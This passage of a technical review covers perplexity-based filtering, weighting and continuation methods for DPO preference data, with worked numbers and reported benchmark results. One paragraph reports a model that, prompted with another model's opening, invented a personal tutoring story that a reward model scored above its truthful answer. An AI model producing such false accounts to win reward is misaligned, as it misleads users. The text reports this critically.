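The developer should then check what the filter removed. If 80% of the chosen responses and 70% of the rejected ones pass, between 50% and 70% of the pairs survive, depending on how often both responses in a pair fail. The losses are unlikely to be random. Where the policy is weakest, it often gives good answers a low likelihood, so the filter may remove the prompts on which it most needs training. Comparing the topics, languages and difficulty of the prompts before and after filtering will show whether this has happened.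 Balancing the task types restores their proportions, but it can't bring back a kind of prompt for which every pair failed.

### Why both responses have to pass

A threshold on each response divides the pairs into four groups.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | What DPO does with the pair | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Likely | Both pushes act on text that the policy might write | Keeps it |
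| Likely | Unlikely | The upward push is useful, but the downward push mostly disturbs other responses | Discards it |
| Unlikely | Likely | The downward push corrects a real habit, but the chosen response may stay out of reach | Discards it |
| Unlikely | Unlikely | The policy's usual responses change only through side effects | Discards it |

A filter on the chosen response alone keeps the pairs in the second row, which can cause squeezing. Fine-tuning the policy on the chosen responses before DPO doesn't address these pairs either. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also filters only on the chosen response, but it discards pairs for poor quality rather than low likelihood. It argues that DPO is more sensitive to the chosen response than to the rejected one, and leaves filtering on the rejected response to future work.

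A filter on the rejected response alone keeps the pairs in the third row. Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 0.3 to each of two equally bad answers and $10^{-60}$ to the chosen answer. Training on a pair that rejects the first bad answer may lower its probability to 0.01, but almost none of the freed 0.29 will go to the chosen answer, and much of it may go to the second bad answer.

These third-row pairs are the worst to discard. When a person or a stronger model rewrites one of the policy's own mistakes, the result is often a pair of this kind. A strict filter discards it because the policy wouldn't have written the correction, which is one reason to consider giving such pairs a lower weight instead.

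### Sums, averages and what an average hides

The filter needs a measure of likelihood that works for responses of different lengths. A 200-token response with a log-probability of −0.7 per token has a total log-likelihood of −140, while a 20-token response at −3 per token has a total of −60. A threshold on the total would favour the short response, even though the policy assigns its tokens lower probability. Perplexity, which uses the average log-probability per token, reverses the order, at about 2 for the long response and 20 for the short one.

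But an average can hide a short stretch of very unlikely text. If five of the 200 tokens had a log-probability of −12 each and the rest stayed at −0.7, the perplexity would rise only from 2.0 to 2.7. In a 20-token response, the same five tokens would raise it to 34. The five tokens might be a name or a number the policy hasn't learned, and they might be the only reason the response is better.

A low perplexity also doesn't mean that the policy would write the response. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that step-by-step or redundant answers often have low perplexity, even on tasks where the model seldom answers in that style. Averaging over tokens can produce this result. Suppose the policy begins an answer in a certain style only once in a thousand times, so the first token has a log-probability of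 −6.9, but the next 199 tokens are easy to predict, at −0.5 each. The perplexity is 1.7, well within the range of ordinary answers.

They also point out the opposite error. A policy may reliably give the same answer in different words, so the candidate's exact wording gets a high perplexity. Their alternative, self-aligned perplexity, adds to the prompt one of the model's own answers to a different question, as an example of its style, and then scores the candidate. This makes a candidate in a different style less likely.

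In one test, Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained on each of two sets of answers to school mathematics problems. Training on step-by-step answers gave 62.7% accuracy, and training on answers that Claude wrote without special instructions gave 59.2%. The worse set had the lower ordinary perplexity (1.96 against 2.09), while the better set had the lower self-aligned perplexity (2.26 against 2.45). Across all tasks and three models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, choosing the source of training answers by self-aligned perplexity gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, against 63.0% for the average source. The gain over the best single source was only 0.66 points. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning and compared whole sources of answers, so they don't establish that self-aligned perplexity would improve a filter on preference pairs.

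Neither kind of perplexity measures quality. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) tested this on models that had become less safe and less helpful when watermarking was used to hide a statistical mark in their outputs. Sampling several outputs and taking the one with the lowest perplexity did not reliably reverse the decline, and had no effect for one of the watermarking methods. Taking the output with the highest reward-model score did reverse it. A developer should therefore use the threshold to decide which pairs to include, and use the labels to decide which response is better.

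### Which model and which prompt do the scoring

The same text can be much less likely under one model than under another. *ABC Align* (2024) reports average perplexities for UltraFeedback under two pre-trained models. Under Llama-3-8B, the chosen responses averaged 6.23 and the rejected ones 7.49. Under Mistral-7B-v0.3, the averages were 6.83 and 11.76. A cut-off of 10 would be above both averages for Llama but between them for Mistral, so it would presumably remove far more pairs under Mistral because of their rejected responses. The two models also split text into tokens differently, so a perplexity of 10 doesn't mean quite the same thing for both.

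For DPO, the natural scoring model is the reference policy, since training starts from it. Its base model is a poorer choice because supervised fine-tuning has changed which answers are likely. *SynthCoder* (2025), which trains models to complete code, scores its data with the base model of the family it is about to train. That suits data for the first stage after pre-training. A new version of the reference policy needs new scores, and during a long run the initial scores gradually become less accurate as the policy changes.

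The DPO loss uses the probability of each response given the prompt in the training pair, so the filter should use the same prompt, including the system instructions and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. A mismatch is easy to create because developers often sample responses with extra instructions, such as a request to reason carefully, and then leave those instructions out of the training pair.

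When they do so, the responses become less likely on average, even though the policy itself wrote them. Let $x'$ be the prompt used for sampling and $x$ the prompt used for training. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x')}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x')-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big]\ge 0$$

The average loss of log-likelihood equals the KL divergence between the policy's response distributions under the two prompts. It is zero only if changing the prompt does not affect the policy's responses, so any useful change causes some loss.

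### Calibrating the cut-off

The policy's own samples provide a basis for choosing a perplexity cut-off, because they show how much perplexity varies among responses the policy writes. A fixed cut-off, such as 10, has no obvious justification. Kutalev and Markoff chose the 95th percentile over the maximum so that a few outliers wouldn't set the limit.

With this choice, 5% of the policy's own responses fail by construction. If both responses in a pair come from the policy, between 5% and 10% of such pairs will fail, or 9.75% if the two perplexities are independent. A developer who finds that 40% of an outside dataset fails should compare that with the failure rate of up to 10% for on-policy pairs.

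Separate cut-offs for each task type are sensible because a policy has few plausible ways to continue when it copies dates out of a document, but many when it writes a story. A single cut-off would be too loose for the dates and too strict for the stories.

Response length needs similar care. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) explains why by proving that, for a long text generated by a model, the logarithm of the perplexity comes very close to the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions. The entropy at each step is the average negative log-probability over the tokens the model might draw. Unusually likely and unlikely draws cancel out over many tokens. The proof doesn't assume that tokens are independent, which would be false for real language.

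Perplexity varies more across short responses because it averages over fewer tokens. Suppose the average entropy is 0.7 and the log-probability of a single token has a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the average is then 0.07 over 200 tokens and 0.22 over 20 tokens. With a normal approximation, the 95th percentile of perplexity is 2.3 for the long responses and 2.9 for the short ones. A cut-off calibrated only on long responses would reject about 30% of the policy's own short ones. Calibrating separately for a few ranges of length avoids this.

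The sampling temperature also affects the cut-off. A temperature below 1 sharpens the policy's distribution, so the samples contain fewer unlikely tokens and have lower perplexities when scored at temperature 1. Two developers with the same policy and the same percentile can get different cut-offs if one samples at 0.7 and the other at 1.

### Text that is too likely

So far the threshold has set only a minimum likelihood, but some text lies outside the policy's range because it is more likely than anything the policy normally writes.

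A biased coin shows how this is possible. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, which is about 100 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails. But its probability is only $3\times10^{-16}$, so in practice nobody will see it. There are about $3\times10^{25}$ sequences with exactly 70 heads, and together they have a probability of nearly 9%. Samples almost always come from the large set of moderately likely sequences, which information theorists call the typical set.

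In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed this as the reason generative models sometimes give out-of-distribution data a higher likelihood than their own training data. They suggested comparing an input's likelihood with the distribution of likelihoods the model gives to ordinary data. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) describes the resulting test as having an upper and a lower threshold.

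Repetition is the clearest case in language models. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that a sentence becomes more likely each time it appears in the preceding text, and that sentences that were likely to begin with gain fastest. Suppose a response repeats one 20-token sentence ten times, and its tokens have log-probabilities of −1 the first time, −0.3 the second and −0.02 from then on. Its perplexity is about 1.16. A policy whose ordinary answers have a perplexity around 2 will almost never sample this response, but it passes any maximum on perplexity that those answers pass.

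Always taking the most likely next token leads to these loops. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that 43% of word sequences were repeats in text that a language model of the time generated this way, compared with 0.5% in human text. The problem is much rarer now, but *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a case in the coding tool Cursor, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An upper limit on likelihood, or equivalently a minimum perplexity, would catch responses that repeat in a loop. The developer can set the limit at a low percentile of the policy's own perplexities. Comparing a text's perplexity with its average entropy, as in the theorem of Mudireddy and colleagues, would not catch loops. Inside a loop, the model gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step, so the entropy is also close to zero and the two measures still agree. The percentile can also fail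 if the policy often loops, because the loops then become part of the sample that sets the limit. Searching directly for repeated passages is simpler and more reliable.

Some filters for single responses set both a lower and an upper limit. *SynthCoder* drops the 5% of its data with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest. *MM-GEN* (2025), which generates training data for models that read images, keeps the middle half. Both papers argue that the model has already learned the most predictable examples and that the least predictable contain a higher share of errors.

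The first half of that reasoning doesn't carry over to preference pairs, because a very predictable rejected response may be one of the policy's own confident mistakes. Kutalev and Markoff trained against one such mistake, repetition, by pairing looping responses with clean ones. They used their perplexity cut-off to filter 40,000 pairs down to about 7,000, then ran DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. On prompts chosen to provoke repetition, the share of responses with repeated passages fell from 11.7% to 3.55%, and the share that looped until the model ran out of space fell from 2.19% to 0.42%. In a 29-billion-parameter model trained on about 6,000 filtered pairs, the same shares fell from 20.43% to 8.71% and from 9.41% to 2.42%.

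*DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains small models to transcribe documents, likewise keeps degenerate text among its rejected responses, unless the same text is the chosen response in another pair. An upper limit on likelihood therefore makes sense for chosen responses but can do harm when applied to rejected ones.

### P²-DPO: a perplexity limit and a margin

Zhang and colleagues trained image-reading models to hallucinate less, using pairs of responses that the models wrote themselves under altered inputs. Their method combines a perplexity limit with a condition on the difference between the two responses.

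Some preference pairs contrast an answer based on an enlarged crop with one based on a partly obscured image, but the DPO loss uses the likelihoods of both given the original image and question. Suppose the crop makes a small street sign legible, and the policy gives the key word on the sign a probability of 0.8. Without the crop, that probability might be 0.001, a drop of 6.7 in log-likelihood. The policy would therefore rarely generate this answer from the original image and question.

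The other kind of pair is meant to make the model robust to noise. The policy generates the rejected response from a noisy copy of the image. To generate the chosen response, the method computes next-token scores from both the clean and noisy images and amplifies the difference between them by a small factor at every step. This time the loss scores both responses against the noisy image, so the rejected response is an ordinary policy sample for its training prompt, and only the chosen response departs from how the policy would normally sample.

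A pair survives the filter if both perplexities under the reference policy are below 2.50 and its margin

$$M=\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)-\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)$$

lies between −0.174 and 0.208. Zhang and colleagues regard pairs with extreme margins as less effective for training. They write the margin without dividing by length, but the numbers suggest that they did divide. The average perplexities were 1.76 for the chosen responses and 1.79 for the rejected ones. The logarithms of these figures differ by 0.017, which is exactly the average margin they report. On this reading, the chosen response's perplexity can be at most 19% above or 19% below that of the rejected response.

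The filter kept 5,446 of 5,733 pairs and removed 287. The perplexity limit accounts for almost none of the removals. The highest perplexity of any chosen response was 2.48, so none exceeded the limit, and at most about six pairs had a rejected response above it. Zhang and colleagues set the margin limits at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of their own data, which removes 5% of any dataset regardless of quality. The perplexity and margin limits were both derived from the pairs being filtered, so they would have shifted if the altered inputs had made every response much less likely. A cut-off calibrated on the policy's answers to the unaltered prompts would test more directly whether the pairs are in range.

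The limits could also miss the street sign in a long answer. In a 50-token answer, a loss of 6.7 on one word would raise the perplexity from 1.76 to only 2.01 and change the margin by 0.13. In a ten-token answer, the same word would raise the perplexity to 3.4, and the pair would fail.

To check the filter, Zhang and colleagues asked another model, Qwen3-Max, to grade both responses in each pair against good and bad human-written answers to the same questions. It judged 510 pairs invalid because the chosen response either resembled the bad human answer or scored below the rejected response. The filter removed 287 pairs, including 236 of these 510, whereas a random selection of 287 would have included about 26. More than half of the invalid pairs still remained in the training set. The margin condition made nearly all of the removals, so the results are evidence for that condition but provide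 very little evidence about the perplexity limit.

Training with this method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the image, from 85.10 to 87.44. Its rate of hallucinated responses on another benchmark, AMBER, fell from 36.4% to 26.7%. Ordinary DPO on human-labelled pairs reached 86.38 on POPE and 34.5% on AMBER. The method also raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's POPE score from 86.90 to 88.21.

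Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the unfiltered pairs, so we don't know how much of this is due to the filter. They did remove each kind of pair in turn, then an extra term in the loss, then the weighting between the two kinds of pair, and every removal made the results worse. The filter kept 95% of the data, so its effect may well be small compared with the effect of making the pairs in this way.

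### Results from filtering outside data

Kutalev and Markoff tested their filter on pairs that came largely from other models, where there was more to filter out. They compared three versions of their 7-billion-parameter model with the version before DPO, using side-by-side judgements of answers to ten types of task.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Wins against the original model | Task types that got worse |
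|---|---|---|---|
| Their own off-policy data, unfiltered | about 200,000 | 57% | Several |
| Their own data and a public dataset, filtered | about 380,000 | 64% | Two, slightly |
| Responses from the model itself | about 11,000 | 64% | None |

The improvement from 57% to 64% is encouraging, but the filter wasn't the only change. The filtered set includes pairs from Nectar, a large public dataset, and is nearly twice the size of the unfiltered one. Kutalev and Markoff also balanced it by task and trained on it for two epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-8}$, compared with one epoch at $10^{-7}$ for the unfiltered set. Any of these changes could account for part of the difference.

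In the last row, the filter allowed the team to match the average result of fresh on-policy data without paying for new labels. But it took about 35 times as many pairs, and the smaller on-policy set avoided the filtered set's losses on individual tasks. The on-policy labels were probably also cleaner, because the team kept only pairs on which three people agreed.

*MACPO* (2024) comes closer to a controlled test of perplexity filtering. It trains a strong model on labels from several weaker models, using perplexity to choose among the labels. Replacing the perplexity filter with random sampling made the strong model less helpful and less harmless. But this filter selects individual responses from the weaker models. None of these experiments compares training with and without a threshold on both responses while keeping the policy, the collection of pairs and the settings the same. The evidence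 for the two-sided filter is therefore mainly the known behaviour of DPO with unlikely text and results from experiments that also changed other things.

### Keeping the pairs with a large gap

Another filter uses the same likelihoods and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about which pairs to keep. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, keep a pair if

$$\left|\frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right|\ge\delta$$

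where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The absolute value means that it makes no difference which response the reference policy finds likelier. They observed that UltraFeedback pairs with a large gap also tend to have a large difference in the quality scores that GPT-4 had given the two responses. A large gap might therefore pick out clear comparisons without any further labelling.

They trained three models with DPO at $\beta=0.01$ and measured their scores on MT-Bench. The percentages in the table are the share of the data that each threshold kept.

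| Model | All pairs | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=1$ | $\delta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.96 | 7.13 (70%) | 6.97 (48%) | 6.99 (21%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.40 | not reported | 7.77 (57%) | 7.80 (31%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.74 | not reported | 7.88 (57%) | 7.85 (48%) |

For Llama-3-8B, training on less than a third of the data gave a clearly better MT-Bench score than training on all of it, and the gain was close to a full point on coding, mathematics and reasoning. For Mistral 7B, the largest improvement was 0.17, and the stricter thresholds added almost nothing. The Llama-3-8B result also depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, filtering left the score unchanged or lowered it by about 0.1. Diwan and colleagues compare each filtered set with the full dataset and not with a random subset of the same size, so we can't tell from the table how much of the benefit comes from choosing these pairs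 and how much from training on fewer. They acknowledge that MT-Bench has consistency and bias problems.

The rule places no limit on how unlikely a response may be, and when $\delta$ is large it requires one of the responses to be unlikely. A length-normalised log-likelihood can't exceed zero, so if two of them differ by at least 2, the lower one is −2 or less, which is a perplexity of at least 7.4. Pairs at −0.7 and −5 or at −5 and −8 pass, but a pair at −0.7 and −0.8 fails, even though the policy might well write both responses.

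If the margin in P²-DPO is length-normalised, no pair could pass both filters, since one keeps margins up to 0.208 and the other keeps margins from 0.5 up. Both could still succeed in separate experiments because their data differed. Zhang and colleagues' pairs came from a single model and all had low perplexities, and an extreme margin among them often meant the labels were swapped. UltraFeedback contains responses from many models, and a large margin there tended to come with a real difference in quality. The small $\beta$ may also have helped with unlikely chosen responses, though Diwan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

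*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps the pairs with the smallest gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, measured under a model that has already had preference training. The rule from Diwan and colleagues keeps pairs with large gaps, but in likelihood rather than implicit reward. Each implicit reward depends on how far the response's likelihood has moved from its value under the reference model, so a pair can have a large likelihood gap and a small reward gap, and both methods would keep it.

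Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, note that researchers disagree about whether the two responses in a pair should contrast strongly or differ only in detail, and approach the question from the policy that training is supposed to produce. If the chosen responses come from the reference policy and $\pi^*$ is the target, they derive an ideal distribution for the rejected responses:

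$$\pi_l(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

If the target is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, with reward $r$ and the same $\beta$, the second factor is proportional to $e^{-r(y)}$. The ideal rejected response is then a sample from the reference policy, tilted towards low reward. A response that scores two points lower than another is about seven times as likely to be the rejected one, relative to its probability under the reference policy. This effect is small compared with the differences in likelihood between typical and foreign text, which can easily reach a factor of $e^{100}$. Under these assumptions, the rejected response should be worse than the chosen one but still something the reference policy might write. Won and colleagues confirmed in small synthetic experiments that DPO recovers the target from such pairs.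 Real datasets seldom meet the assumption that the chosen responses are samples from the reference policy.

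## Moving responses into range instead of discarding them

Filtering out a pair discards the preference judgement along with the text, and the judgement is often the part that cost money. Researchers have tried four ways to keep using pairs that are unlikely under the policy: giving them less influence, having the policy finish a response that a stronger model began, having the policy rewrite the stronger model's response, and fine-tuning the policy until the response becomes likely.

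### Weighting pairs by likelihood

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of weighting DPO pairs by likelihood. It starts from a hypothetical procedure in which the current policy writes two responses to a prompt from the dataset. If the dataset contains that pair, the procedure copies its label. Otherwise, it discards the pair and tries again. Over infinitely many attempts, each labelled pair would appear at a rate proportional to $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. The procedure is infeasible because the policy would almost never reproduce both responses word for word, but multiplying each pair's DPO loss by that product gives the same result on average.

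The raw product is far too small and varies too much between pairs, so they take the length-normalised probability of each response. That leaves another problem. A policy spreads its probability more widely on some prompts than on others, so even its own responses can get low weights. To correct for this, they divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token drawn from the policy at the same position. A token with probability $p$ comes up with probability $p$, so that average is the sum of the squared probabilities over the vocabulary $\mathcal V$. If $q_t(v)$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $v$ at position $t$, after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response, the weight is the geometric mean of these ratios over the whole response:

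$$w(x,y)=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{q_t(y_t)}{\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}q_t(v)^2}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

WPO (weighted preference optimization) multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)$. No gradient passes through the weights, so the policy can't reduce the loss by shrinking them.

If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, the sum of their squares is 0.574, and dividing each probability by that sum gives ratios of 1.22, 0.51 and 0.017. A long response gets a weight of about 0.90 if the policy samples from this distribution at every step. Sampling at a temperature below 1 favours the first token and raises the weight, which can then exceed 1.

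The method adds almost no computation, because the forward pass already computes every probability in the formula. It also improves on a filter that runs once before training, because its weights come from the current policy. As DPO makes a rejected response less likely, the downward push on that response weakens.

But dividing by length makes the method very different from the imaginary procedure. In practice, what Zhou and colleagues call simulating on-policy training only mildly favors likelier pairs. If both responses in one pair have a weight of 0.9 and both in another have 0.55, the products are 0.81 and 0.30, so the less likely pair keeps more than a third of the other's influence. Without the division by length, and with 200 tokens in each response, the two pairs would differ by a factor of more than $10^{85}$.

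They tested WPO on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models. The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Averaged over five training runs, WPO reached 24.4% on a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, compared with 20.6% for DPO, and 33.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 28.2%. Average MT-Bench scores barely changed, though GPT-4 rated the WPO models higher in about 60% and 58% of direct comparisons.

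On Mistral, leaving out the vocabulary correction gave 22.0%, and dividing by the probability of the most likely token gave 23.0%. The full method's score had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across runs, so the ranking of these variants is uncertain.

A more useful experiment weighted each pair by only one of its responses. Using only the rejected response's weight worked about as well as using both, while using only the chosen response's weight did worse than using both and, in most settings, worse than plain DPO. This fits the squeezing effect, because a weight based on the chosen response does not reduce the downward push on an unlikely rejected response. It also suggests that a likelihood filter's threshold for rejected responses may matter more than its threshold for chosen ones.

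### Is it a correct off-policy correction?

Samples from one distribution can stand in for samples from another if each is given an importance weight, which is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution it came from. Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO uses only the numerator. This weight properly corrects for off-policy data only if the data came from a uniform distribution, in which every possible response was equally likely.

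Suppose an outside model writes answer A nine times as often as answer B, while the policy writes them equally often. A correct weighting would count each copy of B nine times as heavily as each copy of A. WPO gives them equal weights if they are equally likely per token, so A still gets nine times as much total weight as B. The imaginary procedure has the same problem because it samples from the policy but keeps only pairs already in the dataset, and those depend on what the outside model wrote.

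The objection is mathematically correct, but how much it matters depends on whether the denominator is available. Ackermann and colleagues accept that the uniform assumption may be reasonable when nobody has access to the model that wrote the data, which is common with public datasets. When the source is known, the full ratio is available, but it varies enormously between long responses. They use a damped form of it to train reward models.

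They describe WPO as a consistent improvement over DPO, but in their own comparison it won on three of six combinations of model and task and lost on the other three. On summarisation, it raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 43.7% to 47.0%, with smaller gains for Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B and a small loss for Pythia 2.8B. On a chatbot task, it lowered the win rate of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 67.6% to 64.5% and that of Pythia 1B from 12.4% to 10.9%. All the pairs came from the same fine-tuned model that DPO started from, so WPO's weights had little mismatch to correct, and the experiment is a poor guide to how WPO handles outside data.

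Weighting can't bring a response into range. The 40-token chosen response in the earlier example had a log-likelihood of −200, or −5 per token. If the sums of squares average around 0.57, its weight is about 0.01, which in effect discards the pair. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that weighted off-policy data still falls short of on-policy data. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, weighting UltraFeedback gave 33.8%, while plain DPO gave 44.2% on a new dataset that mixed the policy's own responses with some from GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison shows how much room for improvement remained after weighting, although some of the difference may come from the new dataset's new labels rather than likelihood.

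### Letting the policy finish the response

In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) change the responses themselves. A stronger model, usually Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes the first 2, 4 or 8 tokens of each response, and the policy writes the rest at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for its ordinary samples. The researchers collect five of these responses per prompt and score them with ArmoRM, a public reward model. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

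The idea came from the observation that a response that starts well tends to score well overall. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scores for the first 100 tokens of its responses had a correlation of 0.81 with scores for the full responses. This figure is slightly inflated because some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical.

They measure how well a response fits the policy using the WPO weight, which they call the consistency weight. It is usually above 0.9 for on-policy data and below 0.6 for off-policy data. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B-it, a 2024 model, after DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts on which a judge compares the model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4.

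| Who wrote the responses | Average reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B began, Gemma-2 finished | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-2 rewrote Qwen2.5-72B's response | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |

Four tokens from the stronger model were enough to gain most of its reward advantage, with very little loss of consistency. The Arena-Hard win rate was 60.8%, four points above the on-policy baseline. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same method raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 35.2% to 37.9%.

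The likelihood of a whole response suggests why so short an opening is easy for the policy to absorb:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\log\pi(y_{\text{open}}\mid x)+\log\pi(y_{\text{rest}}\mid x,y_{\text{open}})$$

The policy wrote the rest of the response, so the second term is in its usual range and only the opening can be far outside it. An opening that the policy would choose once in 10,000 times lowers the log-likelihood by 9.2, however long the response is. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO can close this gap while the pair's weight in the gradient is still 0.28. By contrast, the chosen response at −200 was 160 below the policy's usual answers, and training stalled long before closing that gap.

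Moving responses into range works only if the two responses in a pair begin differently. If they share an opening, its log-likelihood cancels from the DPO loss, which then depends only on the text after the opening. The policy learns to continue well from an opening that it may never generate on its own.

### How long an opening, and how low a temperature

In tests on Gemma-2, the average reward rose quickly as the opening grew to ten tokens, then rose slowly, and fell once the opening passed 50 tokens. The consistency weight fell as the opening grew. AlpacaEval 2 results were best with openings of 2, 4, 8 and 10 tokens and worse with longer ones, which turn the response back into off-policy text.

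Lowering the temperature is more questionable, because it only makes the policy choose likelier words in its own part of the response and leaves the opening as improbable as before. At 0.8, the temperature of the on-policy samples, continued responses had a consistency weight of 0.86, and lowering the temperature to 0.6 brought the weight back to 0.90. An average over several hundred tokens hides the improbable opening, as it does any short run of unlikely text.

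Lower temperatures also make the candidates more alike, which narrows the reward gap between the best and worst. AlpacaEval 2 win rates were 70.9% at a temperature of 0.5, 71.9% at 0.6, 72.4% at 0.7 and 70.6% at 0.8. The result at 0.8 is the fairest comparison with the on-policy baseline of 68.4%, because only the opening differs. By that comparison, the opening accounts for about two of the three and a half points gained.

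Tuning may account for some of the rest. Wang and colleagues searched over four learning rates and three opening lengths for their own method, but trained the on-policy baseline with settings that earlier work had recommended. The gain did hold with prompts from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, where Gemma-2's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 56.7% with on-policy training to 64.0% with their method. When Athene-70B was the stronger model, training on its full responses gave 57.2%, while training on continuations of its openings gave 70.1%. If a developer isn't sure which outside model suits the policy, using the first few words of its responses is less risky than using the whole responses.

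Giving the policy another model's opening can raise the reward while making the answer false. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the prompt asks the model to describe an event in which it made a positive impact on someone's life. Gemma-2 answered that, as a language model, it has no personal experiences, and ArmoRM gave this a reward of 0.08. With Qwen's opening, "A few years ago", Gemma-2 told a story about tutoring a girl called Sarah at a community centre, and the reward rose to 0.23. Wang and colleagues present this as an improvement, although it replaced a true answer with a false story. A policy will usually continue in line with a claim made in the opening, and a reward model that gives higher scores to vivid detail will mark the result as chosen.

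### When whole outside responses worked better

On AlpacaEval 2, training on full responses from Qwen2.5-72B clearly beat training on the policy's own responses for only one model in the study, Mistral-Base, a Mistral 7B that had been through supervised fine-tuning and little else. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, the off-policy pairs gave lower win rates, 46.9% against 48.1% and 65.8% against 68.4% respectively. For the much smaller Gemma-2-2B-it, they were ahead by only 0.3 points.

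Wang and colleagues suggest that Mistral-Base had too little post-training for a distribution mismatch to do much harm, so data quality determined the outcome. Zhou and colleagues saw the same difference between Mistral and Llama-3 and attributed it to the poor quality of Mistral's own samples. Both explanations may be true, and neither experiment separates them. Either way, a strict likelihood filter that removed most of Qwen's pairs would have been a mistake for Mistral-Base.

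Wang and colleagues also tried the most obvious way to combine the two sources. They used the stronger model's response as the chosen one and the policy's as the rejected one, and dropped any pair in which the policy's response had the higher reward. This did worse than using the policy's responses alone. They think it distorted the preferences, since the policy's response was sometimes better. Another possibility is that the policy learned to tell the two models' styles apart, because style alone identified the winner in every pair.

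That failure is hard to reconcile with the finding in *WPO* that only the rejected response needs to be close to the policy, because every rejected response here was on-policy and the results were still poor. Unlikely chosen responses may do little harm when they appear in some of the pairs, but much more when they appear in all of them.

### Rewriting a stronger model's response

In rewriting, the stronger model answers in full, and the policy then writes its own version with that answer in its context. Wang and colleagues prompted Gemma-2 to examine the reference answer critically and improve it with its own knowledge, rather than just reword it, and to never mention the reference. They also stated the question twice in the prompt because they found that this raised the consistency weight.

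The training pair combines the rewritten response with the original question but omits the reference answer that Gemma-2 saw when rewriting. This mismatch between the sampling and training prompts lowers the likelihood of the policy's own text. Although Gemma-2 wrote every word, the consistency weight was only 0.68, closer to Qwen's 0.54 than to the 0.90 for continuation. The reward matched Qwen's. With plain DPO, the gain in reward and the loss in consistency cancelled out, and rewriting did no better than ordinary on-policy data.

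Combining rewriting with WPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 68.4% to 75.7%, the highest that Wang and colleagues report for Gemma-2, and Arena-Hard from 56.9% to 61.0%. Adding the weights to continuation helped less, raising AlpacaEval 2 from 71.9% to 73.1% and Arena-Hard from 60.8% to 63.7%. One would expect weighting to help more with rewritten responses, since more of them were out of range.

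The same combination may not work on another model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WPO did badly even with continued responses, scoring 26.7% on Arena-Hard compared with 37.9% for plain DPO on those responses. The continued responses had an average consistency weight of 0.91, so low likelihood can't be the cause. Wang and colleagues suspect that WPO makes Llama-3 forget what it had learned. Zhou and colleagues had found gains from WPO on the same model, so the difference may lie in the data or the settings.

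Rewriting also uses more compute per response than the other methods, since two models each write a full answer and the policy has to read a long prompt. The results depend heavily on that prompt. The one that worked for Gemma-2 didn't work for Llama-3, where rewriting a high-reward response could produce something with a lower reward than Llama-3's unaided answer. Each new policy therefore needs its own prompt, and rewriting has no setting comparable to the opening length, which a developer can adjust to trade reward for consistency.

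### Fine-tuning the policy first

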